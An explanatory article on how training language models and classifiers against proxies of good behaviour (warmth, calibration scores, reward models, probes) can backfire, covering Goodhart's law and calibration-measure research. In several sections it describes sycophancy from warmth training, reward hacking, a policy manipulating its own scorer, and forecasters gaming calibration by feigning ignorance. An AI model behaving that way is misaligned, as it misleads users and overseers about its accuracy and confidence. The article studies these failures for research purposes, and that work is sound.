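# When signatures of a well-aligned model become harmful training targets

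## Why a reliable sign can be a poor target

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Its developers want it to be accurate, honest and useful, but they can rarely measure those qualities directly because most questions people ask have no checked answer to compare against. So they look for properties that a computer can score and that usually accompany good behaviour. For example, a model that answers accurately on a subject tends to state a confidence that matches how often it is right, and tends to give the same answer when a question is reworded. Such a property is a signature of good behaviour. It becomes a training target when developers train the model on it, so that training directly rewards or fits it. This sometimes improves the behaviour along with the score, but it can also improve only the score or make the behaviour worse.

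### A model trained to sound kind

People who mean well usually sound friendly, so a friendly tone is an everyday signature of good intentions. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions. The paper examines how accuracy changes when training increases warmth.

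For the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone. The preprint includes the instructions, which were to keep every fact and technical detail, add little length, validate the user's feelings, and write as if to a trusted friend. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, adjusting each model's weights (its internal numbers) to make similar replies more probable. The models ranged from Llama-8b, which has 8 billion weights, to GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned versions came across as warmer.

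The new versions also got more answers wrong on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite popular misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, from starting error rates between 4% and 35%. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average is the safer figure to use.) When the user also mentioned feeling sad, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Sycophancy, the habit of affirming what a user believes whether or not it is true, also got worse. When the question included a wrong guess, warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'. An Oxford Internet Institute (2026) web page with the same title as the article gives an example. Most models, asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, call the idea a hoax,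 but a warm one may start musing about how interesting coughing is.

The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who looked only at those tests would have seen little wrong. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the warm models' higher error rates.

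Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth caused the decline. They rebuilt the training set at roughly ten times the size and added a control that the Oxford study lacked, which used the same conversations but left ChatGPT's replies in their original tone. Training on those did about as much harm as training on warm rewrites, and sometimes more. Their Llama model lost 14 points on school mathematics and 9 on the misconceptions test after training on the original replies. They blame the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual test questions.

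The control is good, but it doesn't refute the original result. The fine-tuning by Shi and colleagues broke skills that the Oxford fine-tuning mostly left intact, especially mathematics, so the two teams were probably not studying the same damage. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could hardly show a decline, because the untouched models already sided with the user more than 90% of the time. In a second experiment, with training data matched to the tests, uniform warmth lowered a score for honesty about the model's own beliefs by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models, while a tone fitted to each type of task did better in all three. That experiment had no neutral-tone control, so it can't settle the question either. The results suggest that warmth training can reduce accuracy, and that part of any loss after fine-tuning may have nothing to do with warmth.

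A signature is a lever if raising it through training improves the underlying behaviour, and a correlate if training can raise it without that improvement. Warmth, trained this way, was only a correlate of trustworthiness, and training it had serious drawbacks.

### Three causal patterns

Whether training a signature into a model also changes the behaviour depends on why the two occur together. Three causal arrangements can produce the same correlation.

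A signature may cause the behaviour it indicates. A model that rechecks its arithmetic gets more sums right because it rechecks, so training that increases rechecking also increases the number of correct sums. This holds as long as training increases actual rechecking. A model can learn to write "let me double-check" without checking anything, and that phrase is a different signature, which doesn't make the sums more accurate.

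The behaviour may instead produce the signature, as learning produces exam results. Training on the signature may still work in this case, because learning more is one way to get better results, but there are other ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who changes the grades, which raises the measure without teaching anybody anything and ruins the grades as evidence. Training on the signature works only as long as the behaviour is the easiest way training can find to produce it, so an exam that is very hard to cheat on can be a decent target.

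The signature and the behaviour may also share a cause. Raising the signature alone then does nothing for the behaviour, because neither causes the other. Training helps only if it happens to act on the shared cause, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that even this makes the signature a less reliable predictor of the behaviour. Suppose pupils' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. Once a teacher has drilled everybody in test-taking, the remaining differences in scores on one test come from other things, and they predict scores on the other test less well than before.

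Ibrahim and colleagues favour a hypothesis of this kind to explain their result. In human text, people who want to protect a relationship write more warmly and avoid contradicting each other, so a model fine-tuned on warm wording also learns the reluctance to contradict. Their other hypothesis is that the people whose preferences shape a model's training may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness.

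It also matters whether a developer changes a signature directly or only uses it to select answers. If the signature and good behaviour share a cause, answers that score high without being trained to are better on average, so selecting existing answers by the signature does some good. Training is closer to changing the signature directly, because it alters the weights that produce both the signature and the behaviour, and can change one without the other.

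### How training pushes on a score

Supervised fine-tuning, the method used in the warmth study, trains a model on example texts by adjusting its weights to make each successive word fragment more probable. The developer puts the signature in by choosing or rewriting the examples. Reinforcement learning needs no examples of the right output. The model, called the policy, writes answers, a scorer gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Because the algorithm reinforces high scores however they came about, it can reinforce outputs that score well in ways the designers never intended, which is called reward hacking. Best-of-n sampling is a gentler way to use a scorer. It generates n answers and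 keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.

Developers commonly try to limit reward hacking with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The cost uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the policy gives an output x the probability P(x) and the reference model gives it Q(x), the divergence is the sum over all outputs of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it grows when the policy favours outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. Training then maximises

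average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets how tight the leash is. The thinking behind it is that a scorer is most reliable on the sort of text it has already seen.

Instead of the answer, a scorer can read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before answering, and reward reasoning that looks faithful, meaning that it looks like what actually produced the answer. It can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Researchers build a probe, often little more than a weighted sum, by fitting it to activations from labelled cases, such as honest and deceptive replies. They usually grade it by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking. An AUROC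 describes only the cases it was measured on, so if training then makes the model produce different activations, even an earlier figure of 0.99 is weak evidence about how the probe ranks the new ones.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This slogan covers several different failures, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four.

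*Regressional* Goodhart is the unavoidable kind. An imperfect measure of a goal is partly noise, so selecting for high values also selects for noise that happens to raise them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates probably play better than average, but they won't be as good as their height suggests. This shortfall is disappointing but not disastrous, and a statistician can allow for it in advance.

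*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the relationship between the measure and the goal held. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. The readings are a good guide to storm damage on ordinary days but are misleading in a hurricane.

*Causal* Goodhart is the failure in the third arrangement described earlier, and often in the second. The standard example in language models is answer length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suppose that long answers tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model trained on human choices may then pick up length as a feature, and training against it produces longer answers that are no more informative. They also use length to illustrate extremal Goodhart, in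 which extra length might help within the range covered by the reward model's training data but stop helping beyond it. Both failures produce a policy that rambles, but the remedies differ. More data on long answers would fix the extremal failure, but might not fix the causal one if informativeness and length still went together in the new data.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the usual example, which may be apocryphal, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect it. In training, the second party would be the policy, manipulating its own scorer.

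Gao and colleagues also measured how the damage builds up. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. For best-of-n sampling, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

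R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the one in the KL penalty). The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar hump with a logarithm in it, R(d) = d(α − β log d). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they took longer to go wrong. A KL penalty bought no better gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

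The experiments date from 2022 and used GPT-3 policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the shape of the curve is still useful but the constants are out of date. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial Goodhart from models that weak, and cautioned that their laws might not hold once models could work out how to manipulate a scorer.

### Why the tails of the error matter

A very plain model explains a good deal of this. Let G be the goal, the quality that the developer really cares about, and let M be the measure. Then

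M = G + error.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines what happens to G among the cases with the very highest M, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. The answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how often very large errors occur. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve that describes people's heights well, extreme values are very rare. Wealth has a heavier tail, and one person can own more than a million others combined.

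Take the light-tailed case first. If goal and error both follow bell curves centred on zero, a case with score m has an expected quality of

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)),

where Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, half of every extra point of score is real quality and the other half is luck. Pushing the score higher wastes half the effort, but the quality keeps going up. Among the top scorers the correlation between score and quality does fade towards zero, extremely slowly.

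With heavy tails the top of the ranking can turn upside down. Suppose that quality lies between 0 and 1 and that the chance of an error of size x falls off as a power, x^(−k), with k above 3. Set a pass mark m well above 1, so that nothing passes without a large error in its favour. An answer of quality g passes only if its error is at least m − g, which means that a bad answer needs a slightly bigger error than a good one. Under a power law, an error known to exceed some minimum exceeds it on average by an amount proportional to that minimum. So the passing answers of quality g have an average score of

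m + (m − g)/(k − 2),

which goes *down* as g goes up. With k = 3.5 and a pass mark of 10, worthless answers that pass average 16.7 and perfect ones average 16.0. Whoever picks the highest scorer of the lot is now leaning slightly towards the worthless. Exponential errors mark the boundary between the two regimes. Their average overshoot is the same whatever the minimum, so among the passing answers score and quality have no correlation at all, and further selection achieves nothing in either direction.

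El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the useless case weak Goodhart and the harmful case strong Goodhart. For power-law errors, they derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. Even with an overall correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting less than about the top 49% can backfire. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

In this setting, though, strong Goodhart can only lower quality so far. As the pass mark rises, average quality climbs, then falls back to the level of answers chosen at random. Independent errors can erase everything that optimisation gained, but they can't push quality below the starting point. The warm models did end up below it, which requires an error that depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has its heaviest tail exactly where the goal is worst, so maximising the measure drives the goal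 down without limit. Warmth looks like a milder version of this. It probably fails as a sign of trustworthiness mostly on questions where the right answer contradicts the user, and a model that avoids contradiction seems warmest just when it is wrong.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When the two are correlated and both follow bell curves, Goodhart's law stays "benign" as long as the goal varies more than the error does. The correlation between the measure and the goal fades among top scorers, but the goal keeps rising. The paper also gives an example with a heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal. In that example, maximising the measure sends the goal to its minimum and, oddly, does so faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. Tail thickness alone therefore can't show whether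 a measure is safe to maximise, because how the error relates to the goal matters at least as much.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and doing no more good than it does. For example, a policy could copy the reference model except that once in 100,000 answers it produces one with a score of a million. Its average reward rises by ten, but its penalty is tiny because it rarely departs from the reference model and because, with heavy tails, the reference model already produced such answers occasionally. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the goal, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two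 open reward models of the time, with about 1.4 and 7 billion weights, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which was reassuring about those two models. But they doubted that real errors are independent of the goal, and they expected that later sources of reward might well have heavy tails.

They also note that a bounded reward prevents this particular disaster. Many signatures are bounded by construction. For example, a probe that outputs a probability can't go above 1. But a bound only rules out extreme scores, so a policy could still score 0.95 on every answer without the behaviour that the signature is supposed to indicate.

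## Calibration scores that reward knowing less

Calibration, one of these bounded signatures, is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. It rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is useful to anyone who acts on forecasts, but a forecaster can get a perfect score for it while knowing nothing about the weather.

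### Two forecasters

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Take T forecasts and sort them by the probability stated. If the forecaster said p on n(p) occasions, and the event happened on a fraction f(p) of those, then

ECE = sum over p of (n(p)/T) × |f(p) − p|.

A neural network rarely outputs exactly the same probability twice, so researchers usually group its forecasts into ranges and measure the gap between average confidence and the frequency of success in each range. The Brier score, which needs no groups, is the average of (r − y)², where r is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better on both measures.

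Suppose it rains on half of all days. Forecaster A says 50% every day. Rain follows half of those forecasts, so A's ECE is 0. Every forecast misses by 0.5, so A's Brier score is 0.25. Forecaster B can sort days into two equally common kinds, one with a 90% chance of rain and one with a 10% chance. But B is a little too sure and says 95% and 5%. These forecasts are five percentage points off on both kinds of day, so B's ECE is 0.05. B's Brier score is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.0925.

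Training for low ECE would therefore favour A, whose forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) describes A's method, which it calls predicting the marginal, as a way to cheat.

The Brier score ranks B well ahead because it also measures how well a forecaster tells cases apart, which statisticians call refinement. It splits into two sums:

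Brier = sum of (n(p)/T) × (f(p) − p)² + sum of (n(p)/T) × f(p) × (1 − f(p)).

The sum on the left measures miscalibration. The sum on the right measures refinement, and it is small when each of the forecaster's groups is nearly all rainy days or nearly all dry days. A scores 0 + 0.25 and B scores 0.0025 + 0.09. AUROC measures refinement alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rainy day gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counted as half, and it is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. B's AUROC would stay at 0.9 if its forecasts changed, as long as the wetter group still got the higher one.

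B's fault is also easier for someone else to repair than A's. Anyone with B's past record can read "95%" as "90%" and "5%" as "10%", which lowers the Brier score to 0.09 and the ECE to 0. Relabelling A's forecasts adds no information about tomorrow.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says r, the expected score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at r = p. A reward for a language model's stated confidence can use the same property, but ECE lacks it. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing all of a forecaster's predictions with their average never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes, because overshoots in one group cancel undershoots in another when the groups merge. They prove the same for the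 other calibration measures then in use.

The gap can be large on a finite sample. Suppose the true chance of rain is different each day, always between one third and two thirds, and the forecaster states it exactly. No forecast repeats, so each group contains a single day, and its observed frequency of rain is either 0 or 1. The ECE, computed without ranges, is then at least 1/3, whereas a forecaster who says 50% every day gets an ECE close to zero.

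### Passing the test with no knowledge

Forecaster A knew that it rains on half of all days, but a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster that knows nothing about the weather except past forecasts and outcomes can bring its long-run calibration error to zero on every possible sequence of weather.

The forecaster has to choose its forecasts partly at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50%, and keep the day dry whenever the forecast was 50% or higher. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points.

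A later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), sketches a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. An opponent chooses a sequence of wet and dry days, and the forecaster, who may say only 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, wants a low calibration score (the miscalibration part of the Brier score). If the opponent had to announce its strategy first, including any coin flips it planned to use but not their results, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over enough days, this would keep the expected score at or below 1/k, whatever strategy the opponent announced. The minimax theorem of game theory applies here because both sides have finitely many options and one side's loss is the other's gain. According to the theorem, it makes no difference who commits first if both can randomise, so there must be a single randomised strategy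 that keeps the forecaster's expected score that low against any weather.

A stricter test doesn't easily solve this problem. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, even though the pattern is obvious. A tester could add a check on the days that follow two dry ones, and many more checks like it. But Foster and Vohra report a proof that for any countable list of such checks, some forecasting scheme can satisfy them all on every sequence. They also report a broader theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. If a test finishes after a set number of days and has, say, a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows the test but not the probabilities can also pass it with 95% probability.

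Foster and Vohra recommend proper scoring rules for comparing two forecasters. Such a rule can't certify one forecaster alone, because a Brier score of 0.09 is excellent for B's weather but poor for weather that anyone could predict. The ignorant strategy may also need an impractical amount of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which computer scientists believe no ordinary computer can do efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that good calibration over a long record doesn't prove knowledge, but not that a model trained for calibration will find the ignorant strategy.

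### When honesty costs points

A calibration measure can also penalise a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them. A measure is truthful if honest reporting gives such a forecaster the best expected score. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) examined measures for sequential forecasting, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. They found that existing measures, except proper scoring rules, were far from truthful.

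Their simplest construction divides time into blocks of three days. A fair coin flip decides whether it rains on the first day of each block, the second day is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster gives the chances of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. The coin flips won't split exactly evenly, so the honest forecaster ends up slightly miscalibrated at 50%. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, the strategist says 50% again on the dry second day. If it doesn't, the strategist waits and says 50% again on the wet third day. Either way, the block contains two forecasts of 50%, one for a wet day and one for a dry day, so the strategist is perfectly calibrated.

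Over 300 blocks, the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.008 and the strategist's is exactly 0. The difference is small and shrinks as the record gets longer. But the strategist gets its score by pretending not to know something on one day in three, which doubles its Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167. The problem also arises without an artificial sequence. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a strategist can score much better than an honest forecaster on any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The proof uses smooth calibration error, a variant of ECE that treats nearly equal forecasts alike.

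The Brier score is exactly truthful, but it doesn't meet both of the conditions that researchers set for a measure of calibration. Completeness requires a calibrated forecaster's expected error to go to zero as the record grows, and soundness requires a miscalibrated forecaster's expected error to stay above some positive number. The Brier score fails completeness because a forecaster who honestly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 however long the record gets.

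Haghtalab and colleagues fix the problem by computing the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the days, which includes each day with probability one half, and averaging over all possible subsets. In the three-day blocks, the strategist needs a day whose outcome is certain to offset the day decided by a coin flip. A random subset often includes only one of those two days, so the trick no longer works reliably. The new measure is complete and sound, and the error from honest forecasting is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable error.

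Exact truthfulness is possible if the forecaster submits all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes, as a model does on a fixed list of test questions. Hartline and colleagues built a measure that achieves this, called averaged two-bin calibration error. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, it adds up forecast minus outcome separately for the forecasts below and above the cut-off, squares the two totals, adds the squares and divides by T², where T is the number of forecasts. It then averages the results over all cut-offs. The expected score is a miscalibration term, which is zero for honest forecasts, plus a term for chance variation in the outcomes. Because the variances of independent events add up, the second term is the same however the forecasts fall into the two bins, so a forecaster can't reduce it by lumping days together.

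However, A can still beat B on a truthful measure. Over 1,000 days of the rain example, the expected score on this measure (lower is better) is 0.00009 for an honest B who says 90% and 10%, 0.00025 for A, and 0.0012 for a B who says 95% and 5%. So B has no reason to lie, but A still beats a B who is overconfident by five percentage points. Given enough days, every complete and sound measure ranks A above this overconfident B, because completeness requires A's error to approach zero and soundness requires B's to stay above zero.

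Haghtalab and colleagues had left open whether a sequential measure could be exactly truthful as well as complete and sound. In August, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that it can't. Their warm-up proof, for measures that ignore the order of days, uses n days when rain depends on a fair coin flip, followed by n days of certain rain. The strategist forecasts honestly unless the first n days are all dry. In that case, an honest forecaster would end up with n forecasts of 50%, none followed by rain, and so look very poorly calibrated. The strategist instead keeps forecasting 50% through the n wet days and ends with 2n forecasts of 50%, exactly half of them followed by rain. If n is large enough, a complete and sound measure must give the strategist's record the better score. The two forecasters behave identically in every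 other case, so the strategist does better on average.

The full proof also covers measures that depend on order. It starts from a calibrated record and replaces its days, one at a time, with days from a miscalibrated record. The expected error has to rise at some point, and a strategist can gain by lying on the day where it rises.

This impossibility matters little in practice, because lying helps only after a very unlikely run of weather. With n = 15, the chance of 15 dry days in a row is 1 in 32,768. Gokul and colleagues also construct a complete and sound measure that is very nearly truthful. They take smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for sampling noise (counting anything below zero as zero), and add the squared error from the Brier score with a small weight. The honest forecaster's expected error is then at most 1 + exp(−cT^(1−ε)) times the best achievable, where ε can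 be any number between 0 and 1 and c is a positive constant. The possible gain from lying therefore soon becomes negligible as T grows. They also prove that for any complete and sound measure this gain shrinks more slowly than every fixed exponential rate, so no such measure can make it vanish much faster.

### Label smoothing

Image classifiers show what happens when developers train for more modest confidence. A classifier with K possible classes computes a number for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits v into probabilities with the softmax function, in which class k gets

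exp(v(k)) / sum over all classes j of exp(v(j)).

The classifier's confidence in its answer is the largest probability it gives to any class. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This is a proper scoring rule, and Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, note that minimising it with unlimited data would produce a perfectly calibrated model. But with finite data, a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its loss by pushing the correct probability closer to 100%, and its confidence also rises on new images that it gets wrong.

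Label smoothing changes the target. Ordinary training has a target y(k) of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Smoothing replaces it with

(1 − α) × y(k) + α/K,

where α sets the strength. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the target is 90.01% for the correct class and 0.01% for each of the others. Going above 90.01% now raises the loss, so the network has a reason to keep its logits closer together. Developers adopted the method mainly for accuracy. In one early test it cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 23.1% to 22.8%.

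Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing also improved calibration. Expected calibration error fell from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet and from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

Later results were less consistent. Singh and colleagues found that smoothing raised ECE on ImageNet from 0.034 to 0.059. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) saw it rise from 0.105 to 0.125 on STL-10, another image collection. The most likely explanation is that smoothing lowers confidence whether or not the network was overconfident. Without smoothing, Singh and colleagues' ImageNet network had less than half the calibration error of Müller and colleagues' network and had barely overfitted its training images. On STL-10, the smoothed network's probabilities needed sharpening afterwards,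 which means it had become underconfident.

Müller and colleagues also noticed that smoothed networks make poor teachers. In distillation, a small student network learns to copy the probabilities of a larger teacher. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with another regularisation method instead (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%). An ordinary teacher's small probabilities carry information, for instance that a particular 7 looks like a 1. Smoothing pushes all the wrong classes towards the same probability, which removes much of this information.

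### Errors among the confident answers

Low ECE doesn't guarantee that a classifier's confidence is useful for deciding when to rely on it. In selective classification, the classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those. Only the ranking of cases by confidence matters here. A classifier that assigns 60% confidence to every correct answer and 59% to every wrong one separates them perfectly, regardless of how well it is calibrated.

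Singh and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network with and without smoothing on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. With smoothing, accuracy rose slightly, from 93.7% to 94.1%, ECE fell from 0.048 to 0.039, and the Brier score improved a little, from 0.109 to 0.105. But the AUROC for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones dropped from 0.91 to 0.76, so even a proper scoring rule like the Brier score can improve while this ranking gets worse. AUROC fell about as much in two other network designs, one of which also became worse calibrated. On ImageNet, AUROC fell much less, from 0.868 to 0.851.

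A small change in AUROC can still matter a lot to someone who needs very few errors. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of ImageNet classifier from scratch, varying only α, the amount of label smoothing. When the error rate on answered images was limited to 1%, every smoothed model had a coverage close to zero, meaning it could answer almost none of the images. The models trained without smoothing could still answer a useful share.

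They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object, which the models had not trained on. The table gives the errors that one classifier, a ResNet-50, made on the 9,088 images it was most confident about, a tenth of the total.

| Training | Error rate on photographs | Error rate on sketches | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 6.4% | 168 |
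| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 470 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 774 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 905 |

Smoothing had lowered the network's overall error rate, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have considered it an improvement. The other classifier, a vision transformer, showed the same pattern less strongly, with 125 confident errors after ordinary training and 260 at α = 0.1. In street scenes, a model trained with smoothing labelled part of a pavement as road with extremely high confidence. An ordinary model made the same mistake with much lower confidence.

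It isn't obvious why this should happen. Smoothing shrinks every target by the same rule, and a network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would keep its cases in the same order. Xia and colleagues explain the damage by looking at training step by step. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the largest logit equal to

α × (1 − P(error) − 1/K),

where P(error) is the true probability that the network's answer is wrong. Take two images on which the network is equally confident, with α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes. If the chance of error is 2% on one and 60% on the other, the pushes are 0.098 and 0.040. The answer that deserved its confidence loses more of it. Networks fit some kinds of image better than others, so such pairs are common, and the sketches probably supplied a lot of them. The argument depends only on the loss, which fits with the harm appearing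 in several network designs and, in small experiments, in classifiers for text and tables.

Their proposed fix, logit normalisation, which Luís Cattelan and Danilo Silva had studied before them, replaces the softmax confidence with another score without changing the trained network. The score is computed by subtracting the average logit from all the logits, dividing the results by their overall size (a p-norm, with p chosen on held-out images), and taking the largest. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so two images can have the same softmax confidence but different largest logits. In smoothed networks, the largest logit tends to be higher on wrong answers, because smoothing pushed it down less, and normalisation gives those answers a lower score. It brought the smoothed models close to the ordinary ones in selective classification, but did little for the ordinary ones,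 whose largest logits showed no such pattern. Smoothing therefore left the information about which answers were doubtful in the logits, but in a form that softmax confidence ignores.

### Rescaling confidence after training

A developer who only wants better calibration can get it without changing the weights. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the best likelihood, again a proper score, on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy can't change.

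In the rain example, dividing B's log-odds by a temperature of 1.34 changes its forecasts of 95% and 5% to 90% and 10%. A's log-odds are zero every day, so dividing them by any temperature leaves its forecast at 50%.

Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on three image collections, with α = 0.05. The figures are ECE in percent.

| Images | Ordinary | Smoothed | Ordinary, rescaled | Smoothed, rescaled |
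|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13 | 3.78 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.89 | 6.73 | 5.56 | 6.52 |
| STL-10 | 10.51 | 12.51 | 1.30 | 2.12 |

Ordinary training followed by rescaling gave the lowest error every time. Müller and colleagues had found the same ranking on ImageNet, where rescaling reduced ECE to 0.022 and smoothing only to 0.035, though they hadn't tuned α much. On CIFAR-100 and in machine translation, the two methods performed almost equally well.

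Smoothing still has benefits that rescaling can't provide. It often makes classifiers slightly more accurate, and in Müller and colleagues' translation experiments it improved translations more than rescaling did. A developer who wants those gains can keep smoothing and add logit normalisation. For calibration alone, though, smoothing is hard to recommend over rescaling, which only requires fitting a single number after training.

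Some classifiers need little correction of either kind. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models and found that several of the newest families at the time were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, even before rescaling. But fitting a temperature on one kind of image doesn't guarantee calibration on another. When the researchers fitted the temperature on clean photographs and tested on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones, calibration error generally rose with the severity of the corruption.

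## Rewarding a language model for well-calibrated confidence

Developers often teach language models to reason by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a computer can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This makes models more accurate but also tends to make them overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence on AIME24, a set of competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got more than half of the problems wrong.

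A reward for correctness alone encourages guessing. "I don't know" counts as wrong and earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. The reward also ignores the model's stated confidence, so the model isn't penalized for overstating it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained only for correctness that was asked who had won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. It named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, but the winner was Annick Bricaud.

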